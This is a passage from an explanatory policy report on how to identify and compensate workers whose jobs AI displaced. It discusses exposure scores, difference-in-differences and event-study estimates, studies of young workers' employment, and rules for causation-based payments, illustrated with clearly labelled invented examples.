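Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) asked in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* which of the many scores policymakers should use to find workers at risk. According to Lund and colleagues' summary, no single score predicted unemployment risk well, and some scores were negatively correlated with each other. A weighted combination of five explained about 30% of the variation in risk between occupations. That could help a government decide where to send job counselors, but it is a weak basis for deciding who gets compensation, because most of the variation remains unexplained and an occupation can have high unemployment for reasons unrelated to AI.

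Other tests give mixed results. Anthropic found that official projections of an occupation's job growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, but it found no such relationship for the Eloundou scores alone. Both comparisons use forecasts rather than actual job losses, and as of March 2026 Anthropic had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compared broad occupational groups across countries and found that employment had grown faster in the more exposed groups. Within a given country and year, however, exposed groups did relatively worse when the study's index of AI hiring was higher.

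Exposure scores are probably only loosely connected to job loss. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. A tool that halves the time needed for a task could let a firm cut staff, or let the same staff do more. The type of task also matters. Klein Teeselink and Carey, cited by Lund and colleagues, studied job postings in 39 countries and found that automation predicted job loss only when it lowered the expertise a job required.

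A score also cannot show whether a particular employer has adopted AI. Anthropic's researchers accept that a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills, but they had never observed Claude being used for it. In computer and mathematical occupations, the use they observed covered 33% of the work, while the 2023 scores implied that 94% was feasible. Measures based on use better reflect adoption across an occupation, but they cannot show what happened at Marlow, and they miss work that people do with other companies' products.

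The third gap is that exposure scores don't account for demand. Marlow's 60 remaining processors handle 7,200 claims a week with the tool, or 120 each. If lower prices had brought in enough new clients to raise the total to 9,600, Marlow would have needed all 80 processors and laid off nobody, but their exposure score would have been the same.

Finally, a task list may not show how jobs fit together. Lund's team describes a model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over a run of adjacent steps and the firm bundles the remaining steps into new jobs. Marlow's coordinator lost her job through this kind of reorganization, though her own tasks would probably have had a low exposure score.

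### Screening 100,000 layoffs

Suppose employers lay off 100,000 people in a year, 10,000 of them because of AI. An agency lists the occupations most exposed to AI, and the list covers 80% of the people AI displaced and 30% of the others who were laid off.

The list correctly includes 8,000 people and wrongly includes 27,000, so the program pays 35,000 people, only 23% of whom lost their jobs to AI. It also misses 2,000 people whom AI did displace. Most recipients are wrongly included because there were nine times as many other layoffs, even though the 80% and 30% rates make the list look fairly accurate.

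The 30% is plausible. If layoffs with other causes were spread across occupations in proportion to employment, a list of every occupation scoring above 0.5 would cover 28% of those layoffs using the 2023 scores, and 23% to 30% using the new ones. The 80% is a guess, because measuring it would require knowing which workers AI had displaced.

Moving the cut-off replaces one kind of error with the other. The rates for the high and low cut-offs below are also invented.

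| Cut-off | Displaced by AI and paid | Others paid | Total paid | Share displaced by AI | Displaced by AI but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (short list) | 5,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 36% | 5,000 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 27,000 | 35,000 | 23% | 2,000 |
| Low (long list) | 9,500 | 54,000 | 63,500 | 15% | 500 |

Expanding from the short list to the middle one adds 21,000 payments and reaches 3,000 more people whom AI displaced, or seven payments for each. Expanding to the long list adds another 28,500 payments and reaches 1,500 more, or 19 payments for each. If each payment is $10,000, the program spends $70,000 per additional displaced worker in the first expansion and $190,000 in the second.

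Whether too much of the money goes to workers who weren't displaced by AI depends on the program's purpose. Those workers have lost their jobs too, and Equitable Growth considers helping more of them a benefit in itself. But if the purpose is to compensate people for losses caused by AI, a program that gives three-quarters of its money to others is hard to defend. It would be simpler to call it a general program for displaced workers with an arbitrary list of eligible occupations.

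The results also depend heavily on how common AI displacement is. With the same middle list, 5% of recipients would have lost their jobs to AI if it displaced 2,000 of the 100,000. The share would be 41% if AI displaced 21,000, which would match the 21% of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI. A list is therefore easier to defend when AI displaces more people, even if the scores don't improve.

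Checking whether the employer was already using an AI system for that kind of work before the layoff would be easy and could help more than adjusting the cut-off. If 90% of the listed workers whom AI displaced passed this check, along with 40% of the other listed workers, the program would pay 18,000 people, 40% of whom would have lost their jobs to AI. It would miss 2,800 workers displaced by AI instead of 2,000. Some of the additional 800 would be people whose employer used no AI but lost business to a competitor that did, so the program would lose part of the list's main advantage over an investigation.

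The program should also let people outside the listed occupations apply with their own evidence, as the Century Foundation's plan does by keeping group petitions. Otherwise the coordinator would have no way to claim. Each year, the agency could fully investigate a random sample of layoffs, including some from unlisted occupations, to see how well the list worked and adjust the cut-off.

### Updating the list and deciding who controls it

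Old scores can be badly wrong about new technology. The Century Foundation's 2019 report used scores from the consulting firm McKinsey, which rated 86% of bookkeeping clerks' work as automatable but only 38% of computer programmers'. A list based on those scores with a 70% cut-off would have excluded programmers, who now rank first in Anthropic's measure. It would also have excluded executive secretaries, who scored 54%, even though the occupation had lost about 240,000 jobs in three years, more than any other in the report's table.

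The Eloundou scores are becoming outdated too. Lund and colleagues calculate that by mid-2026 leading models scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. That percentage does not show how many task labels should change. The labels were not designed for regular revision, so researchers still use those from 2023. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index for release in new, dated versions as models and evidence change.

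Frequent updates can make eligibility depend on the exact date of a layoff. If the list changes quarterly, someone laid off on March 31 could be refused while a colleague laid off the next day qualifies. AI might also displace people before their occupation's score rises enough to put it on the list. A program could reduce both problems by accepting anyone whose occupation was on the list at any time in the year after the layoff, and by keeping an occupation on the list for a fixed period before removing it.

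A bipartisan Senate bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (S. 3339), would produce better data for this purpose. It would require the Labor Secretary to name at least 15 occupations every two years for detailed study. For each one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics or another body would forecast a range of employment two, four and eight years ahead, and the Labor Department would later publish how accurate the forecasts had been. Carol O. Rogers addressed a subcommittee hearing on the bill on July 29, 2026 (*Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers*, 2026).

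The occupations named by the Secretary could easily become the starting point for a list of eligible occupations, because one factor in choosing them would be their relevance to decisions about eligibility for federal workforce funding. They would not be a ready-made list, since the Secretary could include occupations where AI was expected to create jobs, and the forecasts would combine AI's effects with those of other long-term changes.

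Other parts of the bill would help test such a list. The Census Bureau would run a pilot tracking how workers move between occupations, and federal surveys would include questions about which tasks and occupations AI affects most. AI companies and employers could volunteer data on how people use AI at work. The government could use that data only for statistics, so it could draw on the data to inform a list but not to decide an individual's claim. The bill would also commission a study of a possible "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program," including what evidence of displacement to require and whether to give workers preliminary approval.

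Whoever controls the list will have to make choices that better data cannot settle, including which version of the scores to use. Under the 2023 scores, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 34.2% of the highest-paid fifth. Under the version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted toward Claude use, those shares are 0.5% and 38.4%. The researchers warn that the adjusted version partly reflects who uses Claude, and they recommend the unadjusted one for describing what AI can do.

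AI companies hold much of the best data, but they should not have the final say over the scores. Most of the 2023 team worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic's measure depends on Anthropic's own traffic. A levy based on displacement would give these companies a financial interest in the results, although their involvement does not make the scores wrong. The legislature could set the credit for E2 tasks and the cut-off in public, before anyone calculates which occupations qualify. An independent board could then do the scoring, using models and data that outsiders can check. The board would also need to publish the list of qualifying occupations that each reasonable alternative would produce, so that a court reporter who was refused could see whether the decision depended on her work or on the choice of index.

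## Estimating how many job losses AI caused

A list of presumptively eligible occupations and the 15% sector threshold in New Jersey's A5316 both depend on an estimate of how many job losses AI causes. Employers' announcements are a poor source, so economists use payroll, survey or résumé data to compare employment with an estimate of what it would have been without AI. Any shortfall is a measure of AI's effect, though it may include jobs that employers never filled as well as jobs that people lost.

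### Building the counterfactual

Researchers estimate the counterfactual from other employers or other workers. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that AI affected and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

Effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A is employment in the affected group and C is employment in the comparison group, each measured before (1) and after (2) AI arrived. In the following invented example, some insurers adopted AI claims tools in 2024 and others did not.

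| | Processors in 2023 | Processors in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting insurers | 10,000 | 8,800 | −12% |
| Other insurers | 20,000 | 19,000 | −5% |
| Difference | | | −7 points |

If the adopters would also have shrunk by 5% without AI, they would have employed 9,500 processors in 2025. They employed 8,800, so the method attributes 700 lost jobs to AI and the other 500 to causes that affected both groups, such as weak demand.

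The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Nobody can test this directly, but a researcher can repeat the calculation for 2021 to 2023, before the tools existed. If the assumption holds, the result should be close to zero. If the adopters were already shrinking by four points more than the other insurers every two years, the true effect is probably closer to three points than to seven.

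The estimate also depends on whether "the same trend" means the same percentage or the same number of jobs. The other insurers lost 1,000 jobs, and if the adopters would also have lost 1,000 without AI, then AI caused only 200 of their job losses instead of 700. Percentages make more sense when one group is much larger than the other.

A second method, the event study, aligns firms by the quarter in which they adopted AI. If one firm adopted in spring 2023 and another in autumn 2024, both dates become quarter zero. The researcher then tracks employment in each quarter before and after quarter zero, relative to firms that had not adopted AI. This helps separate the effect of AI from that of a shock that hit every firm on the same date. The method assumes that firms did not time adoption to coincide with other staffing changes, and that the researcher has the dates right. If a gap in employment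 opens before quarter zero, one of these assumptions may be wrong. But this check would miss a firm that decided to cut staff and buy AI in the same month, because its employment would look normal until then.

Researchers can also compare groups of workers within the same firm. Suppose junior jobs fell by 12% and senior jobs by 2% at the insurers that adopted AI, while junior jobs fell by 5% and senior jobs by 1% at the others. The gap is ten percentage points at the adopters and four at the others, so the estimated effect on juniors relative to seniors is six points. A lost contract that reduced both groups by the same percentage would not affect the result. The method assumes that nothing except AI widened the gap at the adopters. To check this, a researcher could look at junior jobs that AI cannot do, which should show no similar decline.

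Each estimate also has a margin of error, because firms and occupations differ by chance. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. This range doesn't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong, which is often the larger problem.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for many American employers. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, through June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou exposure score.

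Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

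The researchers also compared only the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records back to 2018. Young workers' employment fell 18 points more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, with a 95% range of 11 to 25 points. The researchers describe their results as early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

It is also unclear how far the figures apply outside ADP's clients, who tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the 95% range included zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration, and changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain part of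 it. An agency could use the ADP results with some confidence for office industries but should not apply them to the whole country.

### Firms that adopted AI

Occupational comparisons don't show whether the firms that cut back on young workers were using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, address this with résumé data on about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the employment.

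In the May 2026 version of their paper, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from early 2023. The two groups had followed the same trend since 2015. Comparing junior and senior staff within the same firm also gave a fall of about 9%. The event study showed a fall of 8% two years after adoption, with no significant gap in the two years before it. Senior employment did not show a similar break. These results probably miss some of AI's effect, because firms whose staff use AI without a formal project count as non-adopters.

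By contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that total hours changed by about the same amount at Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots as at those that did not. The estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to government records through December 2024.

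Early-career employment fell in several of the Danish occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The researchers can rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point on the early-career share of jobs at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so an effect of that size would lower the overall share by 0.14 points. If adoption at these workplaces had no effect on other workplaces, it could explain at most about a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

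The Danish and American results may conflict less than they seem to. Letting staff use a chatbot is a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild a process around AI, and the Danish data end in 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employers gave workers new tasks, such as checking AI output, which could absorb the time saved. But the Danish study has better records and surveyed who adopted AI, while the American study uses job advertisements as a proxy for adoption. The Danish null result is strong evidence that widespread chatbot use did not, by itself, eliminate many jobs in those two years.

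A more recent study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), used adoption records for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from 2023 to mid-2025. It found that firms hired fewer early-career workers from outside after adopting the tool but did not lose more of their existing staff. Demand shifted toward people with advanced degrees and more experience. The study covers Copilot only up to mid-2025, and today's AI agents can do much more of a programmer's work.

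### National figures

If AI were removing office jobs on a large scale, the US mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab also found stable turnover between occupations and stable lengths of unemployment in jobs highly exposed to AI, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

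Unemployment rates give a similar result. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Difference-in-differences therefore gives an effect of −0.08 points, slightly in the exposed workers' favor.

These figures are compatible with a large effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap in growth for that group, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of the sample's total employment. A change of that size is easy to miss in national data. Graduates who have never had a job may also be missing from unemployment rates by occupation, because they have no previous occupation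 to record.

Studies that compare industries or occupations give mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts Johnston and Makridis, who linked AI exposure to higher employment in a sector, with Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release. Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before the release. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) cites studies that found declines among young workers in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived.

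### Rival explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher rates could have caused a decline in employment that looks like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and tested other explanations in the same way.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22–25, most versus least exposed fifth | 95% range |
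|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Some of the most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and depends mostly on industries that produce goods, so it may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office work. In a separate test, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at unexpected changes in interest rates from 2015 to 2021 and found no sign that junior employment fell more at the firms that later adopted AI. Both tests make it unlikely that interest rates explain most of the gap.

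Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back, but this probably does not explain the results. The gap stays about the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms within broad industries and find no unusual growth in junior jobs at adopters before adoption. Over-hiring could still explain individual cases, as it partly did at Marlow.

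A 2022 tax change stopped companies from immediately deducting research costs, including software development. That could have reduced the hiring of programmers, but it would have had much less effect on customer service, where employment of young workers also fell. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations is a reasonable test of this explanation too.

Offshoring is harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, and concluded that outsourcing and remote work are not the only causes. But people can do many of the disputed jobs from home. If a company adopted AI and moved its junior programming work to India in the same year, American employment data would show the same decline whichever caused it. Lambert and Schindler used data from online professional profiles and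 found that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson's team used a similar method on payroll data and still found a link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the estimate most, halving it from 18 points to 9, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero. Young graduates may have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson's team argues that this adjustment could remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. They therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a plausible range. Their sample also shows declines in AI-exposed jobs that few graduates do, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

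Another objection is that employment in exposed jobs was already falling before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The researchers reply that this reversal was complete by November 2022 and the other 17 points came afterwards. That answers the claim that the market was just returning to normal, but a slower decline with another cause could still have contributed.

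The best evidence that AI in particular caused job losses is that the losses depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. For each standard deviation of additional automation (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 points, with a 95% range of 6 to 13. Use that assists workers had no significant effect on employment in that age group. Interest rates and the tax change would not obviously produce this pattern.

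### Firms that already planned to cut

A company might adopt AI because it has already decided to employ fewer people. AI would then appear to cause cuts that managers would have made anyway. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed a normal path until they adopted it. They also considered whether a shortage of junior applicants had pushed firms toward AI, and found that adopters posted fewer job advertisements, which suggests they wanted fewer people. Neither finding rules out that a firm planned AI adoption and job cuts together.

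The Copilot study uses a better method, based on the timing of software purchases. Companies often buy software on a fixed schedule, so when a firm adopted Copilot depended partly on its purchasing cycle. If two similar firms wanted the tool but one reached its purchasing date a year earlier, the difference in their hiring during that year is unlikely to reflect different staffing plans. This works only if nothing else that affects hiring follows the same schedule. A researcher could check whether the purchasing dates also predict changes in hiring in the years before Copilot existed, which they should not.

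Timing is another problem for Hosseini and Lichtinger. Junior employment at the firms they classed as AI adopters began falling in the first quarter of 2023, before most of those firms had advertised for anyone to introduce AI. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT led managers to stop filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon, which would save on hiring and avoid later layoffs. These losses would then resemble those at Marlow's call center, where managers acted on a forecast. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot test this directly, and another shock in early 2023 would look the same in the data. Their event study is more convincing because it starts from each firm's own adoption date.

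Expectations about AI could also distort the Danish results. If non-adopting firms froze hiring because they expected AI to replace junior staff, employment would fall in the comparison group too, and the estimated effect of AI would be too close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the fall in early-career jobs.

### Less hiring, with no clear rise in layoffs

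The American studies agree more about how junior employment fell than about how much of the fall AI caused. In the ADP data, separation rates (the share of staff leaving for any reason) fell after 2022, at least as much for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI as for those in the least exposed, so the employment gap between the two groups came from hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers per quarter than they otherwise would have, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 4.4, and that about one fewer left per quarter.

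Their paper describes this as an 80% drop in junior hiring, which is probably far too high. It compares the four missing hires with an average of about five per quarter, but that appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer junior hires would be a drop of about 25%.

The estimate of four may be too high, because it compares numbers of hires rather than percentages. Suppose every firm cut junior hiring by 20% for reasons unrelated to AI. Adopters would go from about 15 junior hires a quarter to 12, and other firms from about four to just over three. The method would then attribute roughly two lost hires per quarter to AI, although AI had caused none. The 9% fall in junior employment does not have this problem, because it compares percentages.

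Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, it may not have displaced 19% of young workers in exposed jobs, because much of the shortfall could consist of jobs that nobody was hired to fill. An official deciding on compensation would therefore be mistaken to conclude from the shortfall alone that these workers had passed New Jersey's 15% threshold.

Layoffs can rise even while separations fall, because separations include resignations, and people resign less often when other jobs are scarce. If a department's annual resignations fall from 20 to 12 while its layoffs rise from five to eight, separations fall from 25 to 20 even though layoffs have risen by 60%. Unemployment claims are a better measure of layoffs because they come mainly from people who were laid off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 California Policy Lab study that used these claims and found suggestive evidence of more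 layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a simulation to show how employment can fall a long way without any dismissals. In the simulation, 300 people look for work at 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. AI systems apply for the same jobs, and firms choose the cheapest adequate applicant. A firm dismisses a person only if replacing them with AI would save more in wages over 12 periods than the cost of firing them, which is 2 when the wage is 1 per period.

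In the simulation, no firm dismisses anyone when AI costs as much as a person, because replacing people saves nothing. But 27.7 fewer people have jobs at the end than in the same simulation without AI, with a 95% range of 25.7 to 29.7. People still leave their jobs through ordinary turnover, and AI applicants fill many of the openings. Each AI applicant can apply to five firms per period, while a person usually applies to about one. Limiting AI applicants to one application per period makes little difference, partly because they still apply every period and no screening system wrongly rejects them.

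When AI costs 70% as much as a person, replacing someone saves 0.3 × 12, or 3.6, which is more than the cost of firing them. Firms then dismiss people, but they also expand because labor is cheaper. Employment falls by 12.2, of which 7.2 is due to dismissals and 5.0 to reduced hiring. The simulation uses invented numbers and fixed wages, so it cannot predict how many jobs AI will remove. It shows that counting layoffs can give a very poor estimate of the total effect.

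### Effects that the comparisons miss

Most of these studies estimate how one group fared relative to another, so they can miss an effect on both groups. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. In the insurer example, the estimate of 700 lost jobs assumes that AI had no effect on the 20,000 processors at the other companies. But some of those companies may have lost clients to competitors using AI, as Marlow did.

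If AI indirectly caused 400 of the 1,000 job losses at the non-adopters, they would have shrunk by 3% without it, not 5%. The adopters would also have shrunk by 3%, to 9,700 jobs, so AI caused 900 of their job losses, and the total across both groups is 1,300. The original estimate could also be too high. If the non-adopters employed 200 more people because AI had made processors easier to recruit, they would otherwise have shrunk by 6%. AI then eliminated 600 jobs at the adopters and added 200 at the non-adopters, a net loss of 400. The original table is consistent with both of these totals and with the original estimate.

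Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects in Denmark. The 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of about 20% of the country's hours and earnings, and 99.5% of workers who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. They also argue that adopters mainly affect other firms by changing their own employment or pay, so if neither changed, the indirect effects should be small. This is fairly convincing for Denmark through 2024, but it would not apply to American firms if adopters there did cut junior employment by 9%.

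Employment totals also combine jobs lost with jobs gained. If an insurer lays off 20 processors and hires eight people to check the AI's decisions, its headcount falls by 12, but 20 people have been displaced. If it hires 20 checkers, the study finds no effect. The same can happen across an occupation. Employment in the most exposed fifth of the ADP sample grew by about 4% overall, but many workers in that group could still have been laid off.

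In Fofanah's simulation, firms dismiss about 22 people when AI is cheap, and about 18 of them have jobs again at the end. A program that compensated people for dismissal would receive about 22 claims, although employment falls by only 12. When AI costs as much as a person, the program would receive no claims, although employment falls by nearly 28.

Counting displaced workers would require records of layoffs as well as headcounts, linked to the date when each employer began using AI. States already have unemployment claims, which record most layoffs and identify the employer. Adoption dates are harder to get, and even California's new layoff notices will not require them. With layoff records and adoption dates, a researcher could run an event study on layoffs alone and estimate how many more occurred after adoption than would have occurred without it. The estimate would still miss people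 who lost their jobs because a competitor used AI.

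## Moving from a group estimate to an individual award

An accurate estimate of AI's effect on layoffs would still not identify the people AI displaced. Suppose firms that adopted AI laid off 6% of their 10,000 workers in a year, or 600 people, while comparable firms without AI laid off 4%. If the comparison is sound, the adopters would have laid off 400 people without AI, and the other 200 layoffs are excess job losses. The two rates don't show which of the 600 people lost their jobs to AI.

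### What the excess share implies

The excess share is the number of excess job losses divided by the number of layoffs, here 200 / 600, or one third. The average probability of causation for the 600 workers is at least one third, though individual probabilities may differ. The average could be higher because AI may also have saved some jobs. For example, a firm that cuts its costs with AI might keep a client it would otherwise have lost, along with the staff who serve that client.

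Suppose AI saved 100 of the 400 jobs that the adopters would have cut without it. Then 300 of the 600 layoffs would have happened anyway, and AI caused the other 300. The average probability that AI caused a layoff is therefore one half, although the layoff rates are still 6% and 4%. For every job AI saved, it must have caused one more layoff to bring the total to 600.

| Jobs AI saved | Layoffs that would have happened anyway | Layoffs AI caused | Average probability of causation |
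|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | One third |
| 100 | 300 | 300 | One half |
| 250 | 150 | 450 | Three quarters |
| 400 | 0 | 600 | One |

The layoff rates alone cannot rule out the last row, although it is far-fetched. AI would have had to save every job that would otherwise have been lost and eliminate 600 that would otherwise have remained.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If the layoff rate is *a* with AI and a lower rate *c* without it, then:

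(a − c) / a ≤ average probability of causation ≤ min(a, 1 − c) / a

The lower bound is 0.02 / 0.06, or one third. In the upper bound, 1 − c is the 96% of workers who would have kept their jobs without AI. AI cannot have displaced more workers than that, but 96% is far above 6%, so the upper bound is 0.06 / 0.06, or one. Narrowing this range requires more data or further assumptions.

The formula assumes that the comparison firms show how many workers the adopters would have laid off without AI. If the adopters would have laid off 5% anyway, only 100 layoffs are excess and the minimum falls to one sixth. Getting a single figure instead of a range also requires assuming that AI never saves a job. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for many poisons, but less so for a technology that firms buy to become more competitive.

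A hypothetical lawsuit in the same paper shows how wrong the excess share can be when people choose their own exposure. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 without it, an excess share of 12.5%. Outside the trial, two of the 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the people who avoided it already account for all 28. So the two users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100%. Firms also choose whether to use AI, but nobody has randomly assigned it to thousands of employers. The Copilot study's use of software purchasing dates is probably the closest substitute for such a trial.

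More detailed records can also narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) found in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 workers process claims, and the adopters laid off 300 of them, compared with 80 at the 4% rate. They also laid off 300 of the other 8,000, compared with 320 at that rate. The minimum for the processors is 220 / 300, or 73%. For the others it is zero, and AI must have saved at least 20 of their jobs. The minimum for all 600 rises only from 33% to 37%, but more importantly, the agency now knows where most of the displacement happened. Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can tighten the bounds further, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

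### Layoffs that AI only brought forward

If a worker loses her job to AI in March but would have lost it by December anyway, a count of layoffs over the year misses AI's effect on her. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) object for this reason to reading the excess share as an individual's probability of causation.

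Their example is a group of former military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess share is 6 / 24, or 25%. If the radiation caused six cases and did not affect the other 18, it harmed 25% of the patients. But if it made every case appear five years early, it harmed all 24. Both explanations fit the data, and a larger study would not help to choose between them.

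The layoff figures have the same ambiguity. At the normal rate of 400 a year, 600 layoffs take 18 months. Suppose AI compressed them into 12 months, so that a layoff due in month nine came in month six, and one due in month 18 came in month 12. AI then made all 600 people lose their jobs early, by up to six months and by three months on average. The excess share is still one third, because 400 of them would have lost their jobs by the end of the year anyway.

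Schachtman Law's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* uses an "urn model," which treats each claimant as a random draw from all the cases. If researchers expected 100 cases and found 200, the chance that the exposure caused any one of them is no more than 50%. The model is a fair starting point when an official knows nothing else about the claimant, but it assumes that the exposure caused only the excess cases, a problem lawyers sometimes ignore.

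Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost instead. A program could estimate how many months of work the group lost to AI by comparing employment at the two sets of firms over several years. In the example of the compressed layoffs, the total is 1,800 months. On average, this would distinguish a layoff that came a few weeks early from the loss of a job that would have lasted ten years, but it would not show how many months a particular worker lost.

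### Three payment rules

Suppose a full award is $10,000, and the agency gives each of the 600 workers a probability of one third because it cannot tell how many jobs AI saved.

| Rule | Total cost | If AI displaced 200 | If AI displaced 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full award if the probability is at least 50% | $0 | 200 wrongly refused | 300 wrongly refused |
| Full award to everyone in the group | $6 million | 400 wrongly paid | 300 wrongly paid |
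| One third of an award to everyone | $2 million | 200 get $6,667 too little; 400 get $3,333 they were not owed | 300 get $6,667 too little; 300 get $3,333 they were not owed |

All-or-nothing payment follows the usual standard in lawsuits, where the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. Courts have often applied this standard by asking whether an exposure more than doubled the risk, which here would require a layoff rate above 8% at the adopters. Tian and Pearl call this test conservative, because the probability of causation can exceed 50% even when the risk has not doubled. Here it would exceed 50% if AI had saved more than 100 jobs.

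A threshold also makes the total cost very sensitive to small differences in the number of layoffs. If the adopters had laid off 790 people, the excess share would be 49% and the program would pay nobody. At 810 layoffs, the share would be just over 50% and the program would pay $8.1 million, although up to 400 of the recipients would have lost their jobs anyway.

Paying everyone in full avoids wrongful refusals, as group certification did under TAA, but it costs three times the minimum loss due to AI. Full payment is easier to justify when AI caused a high share of the layoffs. Marlow's records show that AI caused 12 of the 20 processor layoffs, so paying all 20 workers in full would cost $200,000, compared with $120,000 of losses due to AI.

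Proportional payment makes the total match the estimated loss. Each Marlow processor would receive $6,000, and the program would spend $120,000. This suits Kaldor's scheme, since a levy on companies that gain from AI would recover only what AI had cost workers. But no processor would receive the right amount. In the larger group, the total would also be too low if AI had saved jobs. With 300 people displaced, the program would pay $2 million for $3 million of losses.

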